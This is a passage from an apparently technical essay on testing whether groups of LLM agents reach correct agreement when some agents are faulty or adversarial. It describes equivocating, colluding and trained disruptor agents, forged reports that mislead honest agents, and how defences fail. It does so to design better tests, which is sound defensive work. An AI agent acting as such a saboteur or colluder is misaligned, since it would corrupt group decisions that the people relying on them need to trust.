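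An agent's weight combines the quality of its past answers with a measure of trust. Luo and colleagues prove that their protocol tolerates faults in up to a third of the agents, but the proof assumes that every agent has the same weight. Suppose one of seven agents has earned a weight of 0.35 and then becomes faulty. The other six hold 0.65 between them, just under the two thirds needed for a decision, so the faulty agent can block any decision by staying silent. It can also equivocate by voting for two conflicting proposals. If the other six split evenly between those proposals, each side has 0.325, and the faulty agent's vote lifts both to 0.675, enough for both to pass. The limit should therefore apply to the total weight of the faulty agents rather than their number. The leader also updates the weights, so a faulty leader could favour other faulty agents.

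A vote on one proposal can miss the best answer. In Jo and Park's example, seven agents have answers of different quality, and the leader's is the fourth best. The three agents with worse answers support it, so together with the leader they form a majority of four.

If the leader is faulty or its answer fails to win enough support, the models must generate and compare answers again. Jo and Park simulated the worst case, in which every faulty agent gets its turn as leader before any honest one. The delay grew almost in proportion to the number of faulty agents, while DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many there were. The faulty evaluators in that simulation distorted their scores but always replied, so they had no obvious way to cause delay.

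The worst case is uncommon if leaders come up at random. By Luo and colleagues' formula, the chance that a group of 3f + 1 agents has succeeded after k attempts is

1 − (f / (3f + 1))ᵏ.

With two faulty agents out of seven, the chance of having had a non-faulty leader is 71% after one attempt and 98% after three, and it takes 1.4 attempts on average to get one. An attacker who knows the order of leaders in advance could still cause the worst case by taking over the next few leaders.

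Luo and colleagues report lower delays than three rival protocols, but their formula counts only the time messages spend on a wireless channel, not the time a model needs to write an answer. In their example, a group of self-driving cars must agree on how to avoid a crash "within milliseconds", which is far too little time for a language model to write and compare instructions.

Luo and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to rate answers, and the volunteers rated the system's answers 20.5% higher than those of a randomly chosen single model and 8.8% higher than those of a group without the protocol. In a separate test with 20 descriptions of road accidents, the chosen instructions scored 92 out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models. These ratings reflect how good an answer seemed, which may differ from whether it was correct. The four models in the accident test started with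 equal trust, and Luo and colleagues do not mention a malicious one among them. In their fault simulations, they assumed the trust values instead of measuring them.

### How good the judge has to be

Whether a judge chooses answers more accurately than a majority vote depends on how each one fails. Suppose seven agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right on 96.7% of yes-or-no questions, so replacing it with a judge that is right 90% of the time would make the group less accurate. But if five of the seven give the wrong answer because of a shared mistake or because some are lying, the majority vote is always wrong, while the judge may still be right 90% of the time.

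That second figure holds only if the judge does not share the mistake, so the best candidates are questions whose answers are easier to check than to find. SAC does not use this difference, because its judge has to solve the problem again, which is about as hard as answering it.

A designer could also leave the judging to one specialised agent. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, 2025) describes an "Inspector" that reviews and corrects the messages between agents, and reports that its defences recovered up to 96.4% of the errors caused by faulty agents. But every message depends on the Inspector, so a faulty one can corrupt messages that were correct. Protecting against this takes several inspectors and a rule for combining their verdicts, which is why DecentLLMs needs an honest majority of evaluators.

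## Why a fault-free test cannot replace a test under faults

An operator whose agents have agreed in a thousand fault-free runs may wonder why anyone should pay for more runs with a liar in the group. The reason is a short argument:

1. In a fault-free test, every agent in every run follows the rules and tries to agree.
2. Some rules lead to agreement in all such runs but fail when one agent is faulty.
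3. A network can therefore pass any number of fault-free runs and still fail with one faulty agent.

The minimum rule proves the second step, since it never fails without faults but one false message breaks it. Repeating the fault-free test does not help. Suppose the operator initially thinks a fragile rule and a tolerant rule are equally likely. If both rules would pass every fault-free run, they are still equally likely after a thousand passes.

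This does not prove that any particular network is fragile. The experiments give reasons to doubt that LLM agents that cooperate well are also good at spotting a cheat. But agents that reach agreement through discussion have no fixed rule, and the two abilities might go together. Passing a fault-free test would then be some evidence of fault tolerance.

### Habits that help until somebody lies

The trust in neighbours that Grötschla and colleagues observed saves time when everyone is honest, but it is also what a liar needs.

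A number game run by Ju and colleagues shows how misleading a fault-free score can be. Three honest agents started with random whole numbers from 0 to 20 and had ten rounds to agree on one number. In most versions, a fourth agent tried to prevent agreement. The table gives the share of games in which the honest agents agreed, based on 1,000 games per figure.

| Defence | No faulty agent | Faulty agent following a prompt | Faulty agent trained to disrupt |
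|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 32% | 14% |
| Confidence weighting (CP-WBFT) | 72% | 41% | 14% |
| Trimming filter | Not run | 47% | 23% |
| Scoring by the recipient (SAC) | 25% | 29% | 14% |

An operator who looked only at the first column would choose confidence weighting, which is useless against the trained agent. The trimming filter does best against that agent, but its 23% is still poor.

Engineers had already learned from ordinary software that a fault-free test cannot replace a test under faults. In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) measured how many requests per second several systems could handle, first without faults and then with one faulty client sending carefully chosen requests. The systems included Zyzzyva, a faster relative of PBFT, and Aardvark, which the researchers designed themselves.

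| System | No faults | One faulty client |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,667 |

PBFT and Zyzzyva collapsed under Byzantine faults, which they were designed to tolerate. Clement and colleagues blame years of tuning for the fault-free case, including their own. The shortcuts that made these systems fast also let a faulty client easily push them onto a much slower path. Aardvark gives up those shortcuts, and its peak throughput is 37% below PBFT's.

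### What each kind of pass implies

A proof that a protocol tolerates f Byzantine agents covers every run with at most f faulty agents, including runs with none. A network that fails a fault-free test therefore does not tolerate faults, but a network that passes may still fail when some agents are faulty.

Passing a test against one scripted adversary implies much less. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common set-up in which experimenters replace some agents with ones instructed to "Answer a lie to the following question". Such an agent does not equivocate, coordinate with other liars or adjust its lie to what other agents say.

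*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) reports a test with one deliberately wrong agent among three. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 92.86% to 90.00%, and the paper concludes that its method increases fault tolerance. These percentages fit a test of 70 questions, in which case the drop was two questions. Without signatures, three agents cannot tolerate a Byzantine one, whatever method they use, so the result applies only to the kind of deliberately wrong agent tested and not to Byzantine faults in general.

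Surviving one fault may not make a system likely to survive another. According to the slides by Clement, Marchetti and colleagues, *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Failures*, a system called Q/U handled about 24,000 requests per second without faults and 19,000 with a faulty server, but none when clients sent conflicting requests. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, which tested five leading LLM agents against two attacks that made their tools return false information. In more than 11,000 runs, agents that resisted one attack well were often more vulnerable to the other.

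### LLM agents make mistakes anyway

One objection is that no test of LLM agents is fault-free. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that agents hallucinate and stall even without an attack, so in a long run of successes, the group must sometimes have succeeded despite an error.

A test without injected faults samples only the faults that happen by accident, and only as often as they happen. Suppose each of seven agents accidentally breaks the protocol in 1% of runs, independently of the others. A thousand runs would then include about 66 with one faulty agent and about two with more than one. An operator who wanted to know whether the team can survive two faults would have only those two or so runs to study, and the faulty agents in them would not have coordinated or timed their faults to do the most damage.

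Lee and colleagues distinguish weak agents from adversarial ones. A fault-free test measures how a group copes with its own weak members, but not how it copes with adversaries. The operator should log accidental breaches of the protocol, because agents that commit them count toward f, the number of faulty agents the protocol can tolerate, even before any attacker arrives.

### Networks that already fail without faults

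Another objection is that testing under faults is pointless if the network cannot agree even without them. The smaller model that Berdoz and colleagues tested usually failed to agree even when every agent was honest, so a fault-free test is enough to show that such a network is unreliable.

It makes sense to run the cheaper fault-free test first, and a bad result may well make a test under faults unnecessary. But a fault-free test does not show how the network would fail under attack. If the release team often runs out of time but its agents never settle on different decisions, a human can take over and the payment service keeps working. Whether a faulty agent could cause such a split is a separate question, and a more important one for this service.

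Giving up early can also mean missing a repair. For example, the trimming filter helped Anand and Pappas's groups of agents even when no agent was faulty.

Zhou and colleagues found a practical way to test mediocre networks. They ran each task with and without a communication fault and counted how many of the tasks that succeeded without the fault failed with it. Tasks that the network could not do even without the fault do not affect this count.

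### Rare faults and unrealistic adversaries

*Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case* (2019) argues that Byzantine faults are typically rare, so a system's performance without failures matters much more in practice than its performance with them. On this view, testing against a highly capable, malicious adversary wastes effort.

The paper is about designing protocols that tolerate Byzantine faults and are also fast when none occur, and it doesn't argue that protocols can do without fault tolerance. Speed in the common case is a good reason to prefer one fault-tolerant protocol over another, but it doesn't make fault tolerance unnecessary.

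How much a rare fault matters depends on how often it happens and what it does. If a share q of runs includes a faulty agent, and the network fails in a share a of fault-free runs and a share b of the others, its overall failure rate is

(1 − q)a + qb.

If a network never fails without faults and always fails with them, its failure rate is q, the fraction of runs in which faults occur. A rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for a team of agents that drafts meeting notes, but probably not for one that controls payments. If an attacker causes the faults, the attacker chooses q, so past experience is a poor guide to it.

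Serious failures do not require a brilliant adversary, or any adversary. Clement and colleagues mention a single broken network card that shut down the immigration system at Los Angeles International Airport. Zhou and colleagues injected communication faults, also without an adversary. In two of the three ways of organising the agents, 96.5% to 97.2% of the tasks that had succeeded without the fault then failed. In the third, which had an extra link that carried the evidence directly to the deciding agent, 37% to 62% failed, depending on the model. The number game did have an adversary, but this trained disruptor ran on a model with 4 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the honest agents' model had.

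The objection is partly valid against tests that give the adversary powers it could never have. If software delivers every message identically to all agents, experimenters don't need to test for equivocation. But they should state this condition, because their result will not apply to a network where agents write to each other separately.

### Letting ordinary software run the protocol

A developer could avoid much of this by having ordinary code exchange and count the votes, so that the models only decide how to vote. The models would then never have to carry out a consensus protocol, which raises the question of why to test whether they can.

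This objection is right about agreement itself. Suppose the servers of seven release agents keep a shared log using PBFT. If at most two servers are faulty, all the honest ones will hold the same entry, say "deploy version 412", whatever the models write to each other. But PBFT cannot guarantee that version 412 works. If enough honest agents accept a forged test report, every honest server will record the wrong decision.

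The test therefore has to examine the judgement behind the log entry. It can give the agents the same case with and without faulty members and count how many honest votes change from right to wrong. He and Yu say that an average error rate for honest voters is no longer enough if an adversary can influence them. The designer must then either use a worst-case limit on the number of mistaken votes or count the influenced agents as part of f. A fault-free test cannot supply either number, because it has no adversary trying to influence the agents.

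Gao scores judgement and agreement separately. In his reconciliation task, with explanations allowed, the median was accurate in 164 of 240 runs, but the agents agreed in only 92 of those. If code records the median as the group's decision, the relevant figure is 164.

The code needs testing too. Bano, Sonnino and colleagues (2020) report in *Twins* that it took eleven years for anyone to find a safety flaw in Zyzzyva, even though many projects had built on the protocol.

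### What a test under faults must state

A claim such as "the network tolerates two faulty agents" means little unless the reader knows what those agents could do and what counted as success.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Numbers | n, f, and whether the honest agents know f |
| Links | Which agents can write to each other, and where the faulty ones sit |
| Timing | Whether messages arrive in synchronous rounds, and the longest possible delay |
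| Equivocation | Whether a faulty agent can send different messages to different agents |
| Collusion | Whether faulty agents can share information and plans |
| Adaptation | Whether they can change tactics during a run or practise beforehand |
| Knowledge | Whether they know the prompts, the protocol and the defence |
| Validity | Which agreed values count as acceptable |
| Deadline | The number of rounds, and how the score treats a timeout |
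| Scoring | Results for honest agents only |
| Fault-free arm | Runs with no faulty agent but the same prompts, software and defence |
| No-communication baseline | How often the agents would succeed if no messages arrived |

The faulty agent's position in the network is easy to overlook. The agent that Ju and colleagues trained did the most damage when it was linked to all the honest agents, and none when it was at the end of a line, where it could reach only one of them. Two tests with the same n and f can therefore give opposite results if the faulty agent's position differs.

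The adversary's knowledge matters as much. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* says that most security tests use a fixed attack, whereas real attackers watch how a system behaves and adapt. Defences usually do worse against attackers that can practise on them first. The trained agent in the number game had no such practice, so even the 23% for the trimming filter may be too optimistic.

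The fault-free arm has to include the defence, because a defence can itself do harm. The survey's example is a defence that stops 95% of attacks but would be impractical because it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. In the number game, scoring by the recipient lowered agreement from 46% to 25% with no faulty agent present. Ju and colleagues did not test the trimming filter without a faulty agent, so one of their results is hard to interpret. With the filter on and a faulty agent that picked numbers at random, the honest agents agreed in 66% of games, compared with 46% when there was neither a filter nor a faulty agent. The filter probably helped them agree regardless of any fault, as it did for Anand and Pappas, but only a fault-free run with the filter on would have shown whether it did.

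The prompts must match for a similar reason. A warning about traitors can lower the success rate by itself. If only the agents in the faulty arm receive it, the experimenters cannot separate its effect from the fault's.

### Checking that the fault really happened

Even a test with a perfectly specified adversary may not measure fault tolerance if the planned faults don't occur. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults in their main experiment, but 318 never took effect, mostly because the run ended before reaching the message the software was supposed to damage. They excluded those runs, and counting them would have made the networks look more robust than they were. They also passed their fault-free runs through the same fault-injecting software, set to change nothing, so the software itself could not explain any difference between runs with and without faults.

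Even a fault that takes effect may not support the conclusion that experimenters draw from it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents with false information. In one type of test, the software blocked a change to a flight booking but reported the change to the agent as successful. The agent could detect the failure by looking up the booking.

In 101 of 141 such runs, the agent relied on the false message. Only 17 of those runs support the conclusion that agents trust a false report despite evidence against it. In the other 84, the agent failed to check in time, which is a different weakness with a different remedy. It never saw the evidence in 57 of these runs, and in 27 it saw the evidence only after acting on the false message.

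The same confusion could arise in a consensus test. Suppose E tells A "deploy" and C "hold", and A and C then decide differently. If they never compared what E told them, the run does not show how they handle evidence of a lie. Experimenters need to record both how each agent voted and when it received the conflicting reports.

Such records are hard to analyse automatically. He and his colleagues gave a language model a description of the fault and asked it to judge which agents had relied on the false information. In 16 of 20 runs where the agent had received false information but had not relied on it, the model wrongly said that the agent had relied on it. Final votes are much safer to score because ordinary code can compare them.

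Checking that the test can detect a failure is also worthwhile. Bano and colleagues simulate a faulty machine by running two copies of a normal one under the same identity. Each copy follows the protocol, but the two can send conflicting votes, so together they behave like a single machine that equivocates. When they duplicated f + 1 machines, one more than the protocol tolerates, the honest machines disagreed within seconds, as expected. They also planted three subtle bugs in the software, and the test exposed all three with only f faulty machines. Because the test had caught these failures, the unmodified system's passing result was some evidence that it worked correctly.

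### How many runs are enough

A perfect score in a small test leaves a lot of room for failure. The Wilson interval, which Berdoz and colleagues use, gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with a result. If all N runs succeed, the lower end of the 95% interval is

N / (N + 1.96²), or about N / (N + 3.84).

| Result | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 successes in 10 runs | 72% |
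| 25 in 25 | 87% |
| 100 in 100 | 96% |
| 381 in 381 | 99% |

Berdoz and colleagues ran each setting 25 times, and Anand and Pappas ran many of theirs ten times. These samples are large enough to detect a collapse but not a moderate weakness. If a network succeeded in 25 of 25 fault-free runs and in 20 of 25 runs with a faulty agent, the difference would just miss statistical significance at the 0.05 level (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.0502).

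More runs only reduce uncertainty about how the network performs against the adversary in the test. After 381 successes against an agent that always proposes 50, the operator can be fairly sure that the network succeeds against that agent at least 99% of the time. Those runs don't measure how the network would perform against an agent that proposes 27 with a good argument.

### A test for seven agents

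Suppose a developer wants to know if seven LLM agents can agree through conversation on whether to deploy or hold, even if two of them are faulty. Seven is the smallest group that can tolerate two Byzantine agents without signatures, so success is possible in principle.

All seven agents have direct links to one another, and each writes a separate message to every other agent in synchronous rounds, so an agent can equivocate. The deadline is ten rounds, while a protocol needs three in the worst case. Every honest agent receives the same prompt in every arm, including the sentence "Up to two of the seven agents may break the rules". A game counts as a success if all honest agents make the same final decision by the deadline and, when they all started with the same vote, that decision matches it. The developer records disagreements, violations of validity and timeouts separately.

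Every arm but the last has five honest agents. In a third of the games they all start with "deploy", in a third they all start with "hold", and in a third they split three to two. This mixture catches agents that do not coordinate. Agents that ignore all messages and keep their own votes fail every split game, and agents that always answer "hold" fail every game where all start with "deploy". The network's score in each arm is therefore its lowest success rate among the three kinds of game.

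| Arm | What the remaining agents do |
|---|---|
| No communication | Both are honest, but the software delivers no messages |
| Fault-free | Both are honest |
| Crash | Both stop at a random point, possibly partway through sending a batch of messages |
| Copies | Each runs as two copies with opposite starting votes, which write to different honest agents |
| Colluders | Both try to make the honest agents fail, share a private channel, and know the prompts and any defence |
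| Practised colluders | The same, after 200 practice games against the network |
| One fault too many | Three agents run as copies, leaving four honest ones |

The copies test equivocation without anyone having to invent an attack, but each copy behaves like an honest agent and doesn't try to mislead, so the test relies on the colluders for persuasion. If the network passes even with three of its seven agents running as copies, the developer has reason to doubt the test, because some attack by that many agents must be able to defeat the network.

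Before testing any language model, the developer runs two ordinary programs through the same games. The oral-messages algorithm OM(2) should succeed in every game with working communication and at most two faulty agents. A one-round majority vote should succeed in every fault-free game. It should fail every split game in the copies arm if both faulty agents show "deploy" to the same honest agents and "hold" to the rest. If either program gives a different result, the test has a bug.

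Running 100 games of each kind in each arm would take 2,100 games and about 160,000 model calls, not counting the practice games. A perfect score on 100 games would put the lower end of the confidence interval at 96%. If the honest agents start with the same votes in every arm that has five honest agents, the developer can count the games that the network wins without faults but loses with faults.

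The developer can then use the pattern of failures to choose a remedy. If the network passes the crash arm but fails with copies, the problem is equivocation, and a channel that sends everyone the same message would solve it. If it fails only against colluders, the agents are too easy to persuade, and a better channel will not help. If it passes every arm with at most two faulty agents, the developer can report a success rate of at least about 96% against the adversaries tested, but cannot claim that the network tolerates two Byzantine agents whatever they do.

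If code already runs the network's protocol, the developer can keep the same test arms but have the agents vote on real code changes, half of which contain a known bug, instead of assigning them arbitrary starting votes. The score is the number of honest agents that vote correctly without faulty agents present but incorrectly with them.
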